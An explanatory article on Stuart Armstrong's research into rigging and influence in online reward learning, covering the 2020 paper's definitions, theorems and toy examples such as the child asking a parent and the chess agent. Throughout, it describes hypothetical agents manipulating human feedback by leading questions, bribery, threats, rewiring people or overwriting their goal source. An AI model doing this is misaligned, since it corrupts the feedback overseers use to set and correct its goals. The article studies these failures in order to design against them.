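# Stuart Armstrong's counterfactually uninfluenceable agents: learning a reward function without manipulating it

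## How an agent that learns its goal can come to choose it

A counterfactually uninfluenceable agent is an artificial agent that starts out unsure of its goal and must learn it, usually from people. Because it acts while it learns, its actions can change which goal it learns. The design is meant to remove any gain from influencing the learning by having the agent pursue the goal it would have learned under a fixed default policy, whatever it actually does. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, set out the idea in forum posts from 2017 on. The mature version, with theorems and small experiments, appears in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020).

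### Why designers let an agent learn its reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function determines how much reward a given course of events earns. The designer who writes this function usually starts with a proxy, a simple function that seems to match what the user wants. The agent finds an easy, unintended way to score well on the proxy, the designer adds another requirement, and the process repeats.

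Many researchers have therefore turned to agents that learn the reward function from people. Armstrong and colleagues single out 2017 work by Paul Christiano and others that keeps a human in the loop, because the human can correct a faulty reward function when the agent discovers an exploit. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had already compared this approach to how children learn values, and noted that it lets programmers give feedback and make corrections.

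Learning the reward function and acting on it usually happen at different stages. In online learning, the agent does both in a single run. Human feedback then determines how much reward the agent's actions earn, and those actions can affect the feedback, so the feedback becomes what Armstrong and colleagues call an "optimisation target".

Learning a goal differs from learning a fact because an agent that is learning new goals already has some, and it uses these to judge whether learning is worthwhile. A capable agent can predict whether its programmer will answer yes or no to "Should I do A?", and it may then skip the question or word it to get the opposite answer. Armstrong argued that starting the agent with no goals would not help, since it would then have no reason to do anything, including learn. His examples of manipulation range from mild ones, such as asking a well-chosen person or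 asking when that person is tired, through ambiguous and leading wording, to bribery, threats and seizing the communication channel.

Armstrong's later post, *Reward function learning: the value function* (2018), compares instructing an agent to look up what is right on a read-only list with instructing it to use a list it can also write to, or to ask the programmer. The difference is easy to overlook, and a list that is read-only today may become writable in practice once the agent grows more powerful.

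### The household robot and the password bot

Armstrong often illustrates the problem with a household robot that can tidy or cook. A switch on the robot determines which task earns reward, and a human is supposed to set it. If cooking is the easier way to earn reward, a robot that maximises reward has a reason to set the switch to "cook" itself or to manipulate the human into doing so. Armstrong calls this rigging, meaning that the robot's choice of policy changes which reward function it can expect to end up with. He points out in *Why we want unbiased learning processes* (2018) that it makes no difference whether the robot moves the switch or tricks the person who moves it. If the outcome follows predictably from the agent's actions, the agent is indirectly choosing its reward function.

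Suppose that the human will arrive in an hour and is equally likely to choose tidying or cooking. Instead of waiting, the robot could toss a fair coin, set the switch accordingly and start at once, which gains it an hour of rewarded work. This is not rigging, because the odds remain even. But the coin toss has no connection with what the human wants, and half the time the robot will do the task that the human would have turned down. Armstrong calls the wider fault influence, meaning that the process does something other than discover a fact already settled by the robot's environment. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* (2017) describes such randomising as an artificial substitute for learning, attractive to an agent when real learning is slow or incomplete.

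*Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018) describes a third machine, which needs no switch. It is a bot that earns reward for admitting authorised users to the secret parts of a forum, and it checks their authorisation by asking for a password. This works as intended if the bot can send only that request. But if it can send any message, it earns the most reward by telling every user the password and then letting them in.

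A reader commenting on *Learning values versus indifference* (2017) objected that an agent has a reason to manipulate people only if it takes their word as the truth. If it instead treated their word as evidence, and had a causal model in which morality is one of several things that can lead to a button press, it would gain nothing by pressing the button itself. The reader also granted that nobody knows how to write such a model. The diagnosis seems right and is close to Armstrong's own. In a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, he said the central problem is that the human's answer is not "a variable out there in the world" waiting to be discovered, because the agent's own actions help to produce it.

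### From motivated value selection to the 2020 paper

In 2015, Armstrong called the problem motivated value selection and stated it for agents with utility functions, which economists use to represent preferences. He and Jan Leike took the work further in *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for a workshop at the 2016 NIPS machine-learning conference.

The next stage was a batch of posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical work on the theory of AI agents. In one of them, *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, Armstrong (2017) restated the problem in terms of reinforcement learning and reported that he was formalising it with Leike and Laurent Orseau. When a reader asked how this differed from an earlier formalism, Armstrong replied that it added nothing and was simply meant for a different audience. The posts now appear on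 LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, dated 2 June 2017. More than two dozen of his posts in the index *New(ish) AI control ideas* have the same date, including some on quite different subjects, so it may be when the posts were moved between sites rather than when they were written.

Armstrong replaced the term "bias" with "rigging" in the spring of 2018. He was still writing of "biased" learning processes that February, but had switched to "unriggable" by 24 April, when he began a new two-part introduction on LessWrong. The second part, *Reward function learning: the learning process* (2018), explains that the old term was badly overused. He seems to have put the new word into some of his older posts, so finding it in a post dated 2017 is weak evidence that he was using it then.

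Armstrong wrote the 2020 paper with Leike, Orseau and Shane Legg, researchers at the AI company DeepMind. They posted a preprint in April and published the final version in that year's proceedings of IJCAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence. The paper cites work by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who had been studying the same problem separately and called it feedback tampering.

### Putting the problem into symbols

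The agent interacts with its environment for a fixed number of turns, n. On each turn it picks an action a and then receives an observation o. The *history*, h, is the record of these actions and observations, a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on, and it is complete after n turns.

The agent's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability P(a | h, π) that the agent takes action a after history h. The *environment*, μ, gives the probability P(o | ha, μ) that observation o follows that history and action. Multiplying these probabilities over every turn of a history h gives P(h | π, μ), the probability that the policy and environment together produce h.

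The agent does not know which environment it is in. Its *prior*, ξ, assigns each candidate a probability P(μ | ξ), and averaging over the candidates gives the chance of a history as the agent itself would reckon it:

P(h | π, ξ) = Σ_μ P(μ | ξ) · P(h | π, μ)

As the agent makes observations, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the candidate environments, giving more weight to those in which the observations were likely.

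A *reward function*, R, assigns a number R(h) to each complete history h. The *learning process*, ρ, takes a complete history and returns a probability for each reward function, P(R | h, ρ). Any method of learning from people, whether by questioning them, watching them, or using data they have produced, must end with probabilities over reward functions, and Armstrong treats those probabilities as the learning process. The definition also covers a switch that the robot can reach.

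The agent then chooses the policy with the highest value:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

The outer sum runs over complete histories. We score each history with every reward function and average the scores, weighting each function by the credence the learning process gives it after that history. We then average over the histories, weighting each by its probability under the policy.

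It matters that the formula uses the goal that holds at the end. Armstrong showed why in 2015 with an example called Cake or Death, after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives even odds to two goals, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and it can ask which is correct before it acts. Suppose it scores its future actions by its current estimate, which gives each goal half weight. If it asks, it will either bake one cake or cause three deaths, each counted at half weight, for an average score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which score 1.5 at half weight, so it never asks. If it instead scores its actions by the goal that holds at the end, asking leads to either one cake or three deaths at full weight, for an average of 2, so it asks.

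The repair fails when the agent can predict the answer. If the agent is certain the reply will be "cake", asking is worth 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5, because the learning process keeps the odds at one half until the question is asked. So the agent doesn't ask. If cake were the easier option, with a choice between three cakes and one death, the same agent would give up some reward to get the answer.

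The agent can come to choose its goal because the history appears twice in the formula it maximises, once in P(R | h, ρ) and once in R(h), and its policy shapes the history. A policy can raise the total by doing better at a given reward function, as the designer wanted, or by bringing about a history after which the learning process favours a reward function that gives more reward. The formula does not distinguish the two. Armstrong and colleagues show this by writing the inner sum as a single function, R^ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h), which is an ordinary reward function that the agent maximises like any other. Because R^ρ alone does not reveal whether the learning process was sound, they look for the fault in that process rather than in the agent's behaviour.

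Other ways of adding up the reward are worse. *Reward function learning: the value function* tests them on a robot with two levers, one that makes cooking the correct task and one that does the same for washing. Cooking both pizzas is worth 1, washing away the one mud splatter is worth 0.5, and almost every turn subtracts 0.05. If the robot counts only future rewards, it sets out to cook and then pull the cooking lever, a plan worth 0.8. Once it has cooked, the reward for the pizzas is in the past, so it no longer has a reason to pull that lever. It may then pull the washing lever and clean up the mud instead, finishing with 0.25. If the robot counts each reward using its estimate of the correct task at that moment, it pulls one lever, cooks, pulls the other, washes, and collects 1.05 without ever settling on a goal. Scoring complete histories prevents both problems, but the best plan under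 that rule still has the robot go to the cooking lever after it has cooked, only to make the pizzas count in full.

### A child asks its parents

Armstrong and colleagues use a smaller example throughout. A child chooses between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent. The child takes a single action, M (ask the mother) or F (ask the father), and receives a single observation, B (banker) or D (doctor), so the possible histories are MB, MD, FB and FD. The learning process treats the first answer as final, giving probability 1 to the banker reward function, R_B, after MB or FB and to the doctor reward function, R_D, after MD or FD. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so R_B assigns a reward of 10 to every history and R_D assigns 1.

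There are four environments, each named by the two answers, with the mother's first.

| Environment | Mother's answer | Father's answer | Value of asking M | Value of asking F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | banker | banker | 10 | 10 |
| BD | banker | doctor | 10 | 1 |
| DB | doctor | banker | 1 | 10 |
| DD | doctor | doctor | 1 | 1 |

The example does not model the career itself. Once a parent has answered, the payoff is fixed at 10 or 1, so the child's policy can affect only which reward function it gets. The value of a policy is 1 + 9p, where p is the probability of hearing "banker". A child who is certain of being in BD will therefore ask its mother, which yields 10, rather than its father, which yields 1. If the child knows only that its parents agree, p is the same whichever parent it asks, so it gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The two cases have the same learning process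 ρ and differ only in the prior.

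## Riggable, influenceable and uninfluenceable learning

A child who is certain of being in BD can decide which reward function it will end up with, and a child who knows only that its parents agree cannot. Armstrong and colleagues capture the difference by averaging reward functions. After a complete history h, the learning process gives each reward function a probability, and the weighted average

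e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

is itself a reward function. If the odds between R_B and R_D are even, it is ½R_B + ½R_D, which scores every history halfway between the two. Now let the agent stand at some partial history h_m and follow a policy π from there. Its *expected reward function* is the average of e_ρ over the complete histories that may result:

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · e_ρ(h)

A learning process is *unriggable* for the prior ξ if, from every partial history, this sum is the same for all policies. Otherwise it is *riggable*. For the child in BD, asking the mother makes the sum R_B and asking the father makes it R_D, so the process is riggable.

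The definition compares averages of reward functions and treats probabilities like weights. Armstrong defends this in *Probabilities, weights, sums* (2020), arguing that an agent that will learn nothing more about its goal should act the same way whether ½ is the probability that R_B is correct or R_B's weight in a compromise.

### Conservation of expected evidence

The condition comes from an elementary fact about probability, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). For any hypothesis H and any possible piece of evidence E,

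P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E)

The left side is the probability someone gives to H now. The right side is the average of the probabilities they might give it after checking for E. Since the two are equal, nobody can design an investigation and expect it, on average, to make them more confident of H.

Armstrong carried this over to goals in *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death* (2014). He first required that no action predictably change the agent's probability that a given utility function is correct. Because this gave special status to doing nothing, which is also an action, he then required instead that the expected probability be the same after any two actions. Under this second requirement, an agent that knows a human would answer "cake" must already value cake, and it gains nothing by asking, not asking or tampering with the answer.

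An unriggable agent can still decide how much it learns. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), the post in which Armstrong introduced the paper, describes a coin that someone has tossed but the agent has not yet seen. Heads makes one reward function correct and tails another. The expected reward function is the same whether the agent looks, and becomes certain of one or the other with even odds, or doesn't look and stays evenly divided between them. But if the agent can also turn the coin over, the process is riggable, because the agent can choose whichever reward function would give it more reward.

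It is hard to tell from a description whether a learning process is riggable. The same post has an AI trying to find out whether humans prefer cake or death from two guards, one of whom always lies. Suppose the AI must pick a guard at random, ask at once and treat the answer as final. This process is unriggable. The AI may well learn the wrong thing, but it is finding out something that was true before it asked. Now suppose the AI must first work out which guard is truthful, then ask only that guard and treat the answer as final. This process is riggable, even though it sounds more careful. Because the AI's goal doesn't change until it has asked, an AI that foresees an inconvenient answer can put off asking forever or force the guard to say something else.

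A prior and an update rule are not enough to prevent rigging either. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had argued that an agent could not rig its learning if it reasoned by Bayes' rule about a fixed but unknown reward function. In a comment on *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020), Armstrong agreed, provided that the prior is about things the agent cannot influence. His counterexample was an entirely riggable agent that starts with even odds on cake and death and updates on whatever its programmer says.

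### Giving up reward under every goal

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse for it whatever its goal turns out to be. Armstrong and colleagues show this by modifying BD so that the child receives a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, under both reward functions.

| Action and answer | Reward under R_B | Reward under R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask mother, "banker" | 9 | 0 |
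| Ask father, "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Under either reward function, asking the father is better by 1. But the child will be judged by R_B if it asks its mother and by R_D if it asks its father, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks its mother.

In the paper, a policy π′ *sacrifices reward with certainty* to a policy π at a partial history h_m if every outcome possible under π scores higher than every outcome possible under π′. This must hold for every reward function to which ρ gives nonzero probability after at least one complete history.

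Ordinary running costs have the same effect as the added penalty in this example. *Reward function learning* points out that Armstrong's robot with two levers would have scored higher under both the cooking reward and the washing reward if it had stopped after cooking instead of travelling on to the cooking lever.

Unriggable processes do not have this fault. *Proposition 6* of the paper is that if ρ is unriggable, a policy that maximises the value V never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy. If the best policy π* did sacrifice reward with certainty to some policy π, each reward function would have a threshold that every outcome of π exceeds and every outcome of π* falls short of, such as 9.5 for R_B and 0.5 for R_D in the table. An expected reward function is a weighted average of the reward functions, and its threshold is the average of their thresholds with the same weights.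 The value of π is therefore above the threshold for its expected reward function, and the value of π* is below the threshold for its own. Since ρ is unriggable, the two policies have the same expected reward function and hence the same threshold. So π would have a higher value than π*, which contradicts π* being the best policy.

The reverse fails as it stands, as the child without the penalty shows. Its learning process in BD is riggable, but each reward function assigns the same reward to every history, so the child has nothing to sacrifice. To get an exact equivalence, the paper allows the reward functions to be replaced using an *affine relabelling* σ, which maps any mixture of R and R′ to the same mixture of their replacements. The relabelled process, σ∘ρ, responds to each history just as ρ does, but with the new reward functions in place of the old ones.

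By Theorem 7, ρ is riggable if and only if, for some affine relabelling σ, the policy that maximises the value of σ∘ρ sacrifices reward with certainty.

One direction follows from Proposition 6. Because σ respects averages, relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable, so no relabelling of it can produce a sacrifice. For the other direction, Armstrong and colleagues take the longest partial history from which two policies still lead to different expected reward functions. The two policies must differ in their next action, with one taking a and the other a′. They then choose new reward functions that all give exactly 1 more after a′ than after a, and 0 if the agent takes neither action. They set the reward levels so that the reward function the agent expects after a gives high reward and the one it expects after a′ gives low reward.

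For the child in BD, the relabelled R_B would give a reward of 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, while the relabelled R_D would give −1 and 0. Asking the father is therefore better by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks its mother, because that leads to the relabelled R_B and a reward of 1, while asking its father would lead to the relabelled R_D and a reward of 0.

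The paper's definition requires a relabelling to keep different reward functions different, but the relabelling in the proof moves them all onto a single line and can merge some of them. This small gap in the wording is harmless if there are finitely many reward functions, because a slight adjustment to the map separates them again and the argument's inequalities, which are all strict, still hold.

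The theorem implies that a designer who wants a guarantee that the agent won't sacrifice reward, whatever the rewards turn out to be, has to make the learning process unriggable. It does not predict that a given riggable agent will sacrifice reward, since the relabelled rewards may look nothing like those its designer had in mind.

### An agent that arranges to lose at chess

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A fair coin toss will decide its side. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward function is R_white, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its reward function is R_black, which is 1 − R_white. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides.

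The agent has a 50% chance of ending up with R_white whether or not it inverts, so the process is unriggable. But if it inverts, it will be rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so it inverts and then loses.

Armstrong had noticed the same weakness four years earlier, in an AI that learns its goals from people. *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* (2016) lists things an AI could do, when two goals are equally likely, without shifting the expected odds. It could ask people casually or emphatically, or not ask at all. It could also build a robot that rewires people to answer at random, or one that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. The last option is the chess agent's trick applied to people. It works only when the odds are even, because reversing a 70% chance would make it 30%, which the condition forbids.

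The 2014 post on cake and death had already come close to identifying the cause. It describes an agent that thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right goal. The agent knows that one is easy to produce and that attempts at the other succeed one time in ten, but not which is which. Someone it trusts then says that the right task is the hard one. Cake and death remain equally likely, so the agent's expected goal hasn't changed. But the agent would have preferred to silence the speaker, because it can now expect a utility of no more than 0.1, even after learning everything else.

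The remark combines a claim about the goal with a claim about the world, so a condition on the goal alone misses it. Armstrong proposed extending the condition so that the expected probability of any statement combining goals with facts that do not depend on the agent's actions should also be the same whatever the agent does. He suspected that this would be enough, but added that he had thought the same about the original condition. The chess agent violates the extended condition. Inverting the assignment does not affect how the coin lands, but the probability of "the coin lands heads and R_white is correct" is ½ if the agent leaves the assignment alone and 0 if it inverts it.

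### Learning about the environment

The stronger property in the 2020 paper goes further and requires that the goal depend on the environment alone. Let η be a fixed rule that gives, for each environment μ, the probability P(R | η, μ) of each reward function. A learning process ρ is *uninfluenceable* for the prior ξ if there is some η such that, for every reward function R and complete history h,

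P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent uses its history to work out which environment it is probably in, and η converts that into probabilities for reward functions. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out, but not which environment it is in. If no such η exists, the process is *influenceable*.

The chess agent's learning process is influenceable. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent knows everything about the toss. The rule η would have to assign R_white to that environment if the agent left the assignment alone and R_black if the agent inverted it, but η does not depend on the agent's actions.

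The child passes the test when its prior ξ₁ makes BB and DD equally likely. The required η assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD. In both worlds the parents agree on the career, so asking either one tells the child which world it is in.

Now let the prior ξ₂ give each of the four environments a probability of ¼. Whichever parent the child asks, it is equally likely to hear "banker" or "doctor", so the expected reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D and the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable. To prove this by contradiction, suppose that a suitable η exists.

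- After MB (the mother answers "banker"), the environments BB and BD remain, equally likely, and ρ is certain of R_B. The average of P(R_B | η, BB) and P(R_B | η, BD) must therefore be 1. Neither can exceed 1, so P(R_B | η, BD) = 1.
- After FD (the father answers "doctor"), BD and DD remain, equally likely, and ρ is certain of R_D. By the same reasoning, P(R_D | η, BD) = 1.

Both cannot hold, so there is no such η. In BD, the correct career depends on whom the child happens to ask.

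Statisticians distinguish a treatment's effect on each individual from its average effect over a population. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guessed that uninfluenceability is like requiring zero effect for every individual, and unriggability like requiring zero effect on average. Under ξ₂, asking the mother instead of the father changes the result from doctor to banker in BD and from banker to doctor in DB. The two effects cancel on average because the environments are equally likely.

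Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, start from any partial history h_m, follow any policy π, and compute the expected probability of a reward function R, using the definition of uninfluenceability to replace P(R | h, ρ):

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · P(R | h, ρ)
= Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · P(μ | h, ξ)
= Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h_m, ξ)

In the last step, conservation of expected evidence implies that the average of the agent's later probabilities that the environment is μ equals its present probability, which does not depend on the policy π. The expected probability of each reward function is therefore the same for all policies, and so is the expected reward function.

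### From unriggable back to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, *Theorem 4*. Let ρ be unriggable for the prior ξ. Then there are a second learning process ρ′ and a prior ξ′, possibly over a larger set of environments, with these properties:

- ξ′ gives the same probability as ξ to each observation, after every history and action.
- ρ and ρ′ have the same average reward function e(h) after every complete history.
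- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The larger set can always be the set of all deterministic environments, in which the history and the agent's action determine the next observation.

The contradiction under ξ₂ shows that the original reward functions will not do, so the theorem uses mixtures of them. For the child, the paper's construction assigns these:

| Environment | Reward function assigned |
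|---|---|
| BB | 3/2·R_B − 1/2·R_D |
| BD | 1/2·R_B + 1/2·R_D |
| DB | 1/2·R_B + 1/2·R_D |
| DD | 3/2·R_D − 1/2·R_B |

The construction starts from the even mixture of R_B and R_D that the child holds before asking anyone. Hearing "banker" from a parent would shift the child to R_B, a change of ½R_B − ½R_D, and hearing "doctor" would shift it by the same amount the other way. Each environment is assigned the starting mixture plus the shifts from both parents' answers. The two shifts add up in BB and cancel in BD and DB. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", BB and BD remain possible. The shifts from the father's two possible answers average to zero, so the average of the reward functions for BB and BD is R_B, the same as under the original process.

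The coefficient −1/2 is legitimate as a weight in a new reward function, though it could not be a probability. The solution is not unique, since assigning 2R_B to BB, 2R_D to DD and zero reward to the other two works equally well.

The theorem sometimes requires environments that could not exist. In one variant, the parents write down their answers beforehand, the child picks a parent, and then both answers are revealed. The child now knows which of the four environments it is in, so no unknown answer is left to average over. The construction therefore adds twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what its parents had already written. Each of the sixteen environments gets a probability of 1/16, and the impossible effects cancel out, so the child expects to see the same things as it would without the added environments.

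In 2021 Armstrong gave a more intuitive picture of the equivalence, in which a robot replaces the child and a ghost has an opinion about the right career. The ghost waits until the robot has decided which parent to ask, then possesses that parent and answers in their place. There are now only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might hold, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the ghost favours banking with the probability that the mother would have said "banker", P(BB) + P(BD), the robot sees each answer with the same probability as before. The probabilities also match if the robot asks the father, because an unriggable process requires BD and DB to be equally likely.

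The two stories differ once the robot learns something extra. Suppose it starts from ξ₂ and finds its mother's diary, which reveals that she would say "banker". Only BB and BD remain, and they are equally likely. Asking the mother is now worth 10 and asking the father 5.5, so the robot has a reason to prefer asking its mother, and the process has become riggable. A diary belonging to the ghost would not make the process riggable, because it would change what the robot expects from both parents by the same amount. Nor would a parent's diary if the parents had agreed on an answer in advance.

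Without a common cause of this kind, BD and DB are equally likely only by coincidence, and most new information will change that. One exception is learning only that the parents disagree, which leaves BD and DB equally likely and the robot still unable to rig the outcome. Strictly speaking, if the robot could find the diary during the run, the process was riggable from the start, because the definition covers every partial history. The practical danger is information that the designer left out of the model. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant who answers at random. The process is unriggable until the robot knows in advance what the adult will say. The paper gives this danger as the reason for wanting a stronger property.

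An unriggable process and its uninfluenceable equivalent have the same average reward function after every history, so they give every policy the same value and have the same optimal behaviour. A manipulation that increases expected value under one therefore does so under both. Theorem 4 does not guarantee that an unriggable process is safe, even when the designer has found its uninfluenceable equivalent.

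For the chess agent, the paper's construction requires four environments, each with a probability of ¼. In the two realistic ones, the coin lands the same way whether or not the agent inverts its reward. The shifts cancel in both, leaving an even mixture of R_white and R_black that gives a reward of ½ whoever wins. In the other two, inverting the reward would change how the coin lands, and the assigned reward function favours one side. Formally, the agent is now discovering a fact beyond its control, but that fact is whether the coin would have landed differently if the agent had acted differently. The agent still does best by inverting its reward and losing the game.

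## Counterfactual learning: pursuing the reward a default policy would have revealed

The chess agent benefits from swapping its reward functions because the swap determines which one it ends up with. Counterfactual learning instead gives it the reward function it would have had if it had left the assignment alone. If the coin lands heads, the agent is then rewarded when white wins, whether or not it made the swap. Because it is playing white, it tries to win.

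Armstrong and colleagues introduce the general form of this remedy with an envelope that contains a reward function. They compare three instructions that people might give to a new agent:

- Maximise the reward that we wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise whatever reward this envelope contains in an hour.
- Maximise the reward that this envelope would have contained in an hour if we had not turned you on.

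If the agent properly obeys the instruction about the past, it can investigate what people wrote but cannot change it, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. The instruction about the coming hour is highly riggable, because the agent can write in an easy reward itself. The hypothetical instruction also concerns the coming hour but is uninfluenceable. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what people would have written in its absence.

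### From stratified indifference to a default policy

Armstrong had been developing the idea since 2016 under the name *stratification*. He first intended it to make an AI indifferent to which of two goals people chose for it. One simple method scores the AI as if its actions had not changed the odds of each goal being chosen. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference* shows how an AI with a lottery ticket could exploit that method.

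People are equally likely to choose the utility function u or the utility function v. The ticket wins with probability 0.1, and the winnings would let the AI raise whichever function people choose to 1. Without the winnings, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. If the AI leaves people alone, it can expect 0.1 when they choose u and 0.55 when they choose v, for an average of 0.325. If it can instead make them choose u exactly when the ticket wins, u is worth 1 whenever they choose it and v is worth 0.5. The simple method still gives the two cases equal weight, so the AI's score rises to 0.75 even though the ticket is no more likely to win.

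Under stratification, the AI's goal in each possible course of events is the one people would have chosen if the AI had taken a default action. The trick now lowers the score to 0.3. The trick makes no difference if the ticket loses, or if the ticket wins and people would have chosen u anyway. But if the ticket wins and people would have chosen v, the AI has diverted the winnings to u, leaving v at 0.5 when it could have been 1.

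Stratified indifference did not always produce indifference. In *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference*, Armstrong describes an AI that can expect people to choose whichever of two functions will turn out to be worthless. A stratified AI takes an action that swaps the functions' values, raising its score from 0 to 1. He thought this sensible, since it amounts to working out what people will choose and then serving that goal. This behaviour looks much more like learning than indifference.

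*Simplified explanation of stratification*, which Armstrong had posted by the end of August 2016, applies the scheme to an AI that will read its goal from a piece of paper in an hour and could overwrite the paper before then. Under stratification, the AI judges each action by how well it serves u in the cases where the paper would have named u by default, and v in the cases where the paper would have named v. Overwriting the paper therefore gains the AI nothing. It may even do harm by the AI's own standard, because a later version of the AI that follows the paper would pursue the wrong goal.

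At this stage the default was to do nothing. In September, *Stratified learning and action* pointed out that the default could also be an "obsessive learning policy". A post dated 2 June 2017 gave a version in terms of reinforcement learning and introduced the name "counterfactually uninfluenceable agents". In a comment on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, Armstrong said that this post replaced the one on stratified learning.

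### The hidden initial state

The 2017 posts describe the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent cannot see the environment's state directly. Each action moves the environment to a new state, possibly at random, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state.

No action can affect the initial state, s₀. Armstrong therefore took as his model of proper learning a process that is *initial-state determined*, meaning that the agent learns about its reward function only by learning about s₀. The counterfactual construction turns any learning process ρ into one of this kind, given a default policy π:

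P(R | h, ρ_π) = Σ_s P(s₀ = s | h) · Σ_h′ P(h′ | π, s₀ = s) · P(R | h′, ρ)

The agent uses its real history, h, only as evidence about the initial state. For each possible initial state, it considers the histories h′ that the default policy would have produced and the reward function that ρ would have returned after each one.

A complication is that the same situation can have several descriptions, which place the chance events at different moments. Armstrong's example is a robot that can either wait for a person to choose between reward functions 0 and 1 or pick one at random itself. Either way, each result has a probability of ½. Three environments fit this description:

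- In μ, there is one initial state, and chance settles the result after the robot has acted.
- In μ′, there are two equally likely initial states. Each fixes a single result, which the robot gets whether it waits or randomises.
- In μ″, there are also two equally likely initial states, but they fix only what the person would choose. The robot's own pick is still random.

A robot that acts once has the same experiences in all three environments, but they differ in what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. Suppose the robot randomises and gets 1. In μ, the probability that the person would have chosen 0 is 0.5, because the two results are unrelated. In μ′, the probability is 0, because getting 1 means the initial state was one in which the person would also have chosen 1 if the robot had waited. In μ″, the probability is again 0.5.

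Armstrong calls environments *counterfactually equivalent* if they agree on all such questions, as μ and μ″ do. By his 2017 definition, a learning process is uninfluenceable if it is initial-state determined in some environment that is counterfactually equivalent to the real one. Without the requirement of equivalence, tossing a coin would count as learning. Suppose the real environment is μ. If a robot learns only from the person, its learning process is uninfluenceable because it is initial-state determined in μ″. If the robot also treats its own random pick as an answer, the process is initial-state determined only in μ′, where the pick happens to reveal the person's choice. The process is therefore influenceable, since μ′ is not counterfactually equivalent to μ.

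The child's two priors differ in the same way. Under both, each answer has a probability of ½. But if the child asks its mother and hears "banker", the probability that its father would have answered "doctor" is 0 if the parents always agree and ½ if all four environments are equally likely.

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, explains the distinction using several agents. Two environments are equivalent if a single agent cannot tell them apart within a given number of turns. They are counterfactually equivalent if even a group of agents could not do so by pooling their observations. Random outcomes are shared across the group, so any two agents that are in the same state on the same turn and take the same action move to the same next state.

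His main theorem is that, for any finite number of turns, every POMDP is counterfactually equivalent to a deterministic one, in which only the initial state is uncertain. The proof settles every chance event in advance and stores the results in the initial state. For an example with five states and two actions, this construction produces 488,281,250 states, although eight would be enough.

The theorem matters because the counterfactual formula can give different results even in counterfactually equivalent environments. μ has only one initial state, so the robot has nothing to learn about it, and the formula keeps the odds at one half even after the robot has waited and heard the person's choice. In μ″ the initial state fixes that choice, and the robot learns it by waiting. A designer who wants the agent to listen to people therefore has to model their answers as already settled, and the theorem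 guarantees that such a model exists. Armstrong also proves that all deterministic versions of an environment allow the same processes for learning about the initial state, so the designer can use the smallest.

### The 2020 formula

The 2020 paper does without the hidden state and places the agent's uncertainty in the environment μ itself. For a learning process ρ and a default policy π, it defines

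P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

To apply the formula, we fix an environment, calculate how likely each complete history is under the default policy, and average the probabilities that ρ gives to R after those histories, using the likelihoods as weights. The result depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does. η_π is therefore the kind of rule that uninfluenceability requires, so the resulting learning process, ρ_π, is uninfluenceable no matter how much the agent could influence ρ. The earlier caution about chance still applies, because if a single environment left a parent's answer to chance, η_π would average over the possible answers, and hearing the actual answer would not change that average.

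If the child's prior makes all four environments equally likely and the default policy is to ask the mother, then η_π assigns R_B to BB and BD, where she would answer "banker", and R_D to DB and DD. If the child asks her, it learns the correct reward function from her answer, as before. If it asks its father and hears "banker", BB and DB remain possible and equally likely, so each career is still equally likely to be the right one. A child that has to act on what it learns therefore gains nothing by asking him.

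The construction also removes the sacrifice of reward described earlier, in which a child certain of being in BD accepted a penalty of 1 to hear "banker" from its mother. The counterfactual child already knows what she would say, so R_B applies whichever parent it asks. It therefore asks its father and receives 10 instead of 9.

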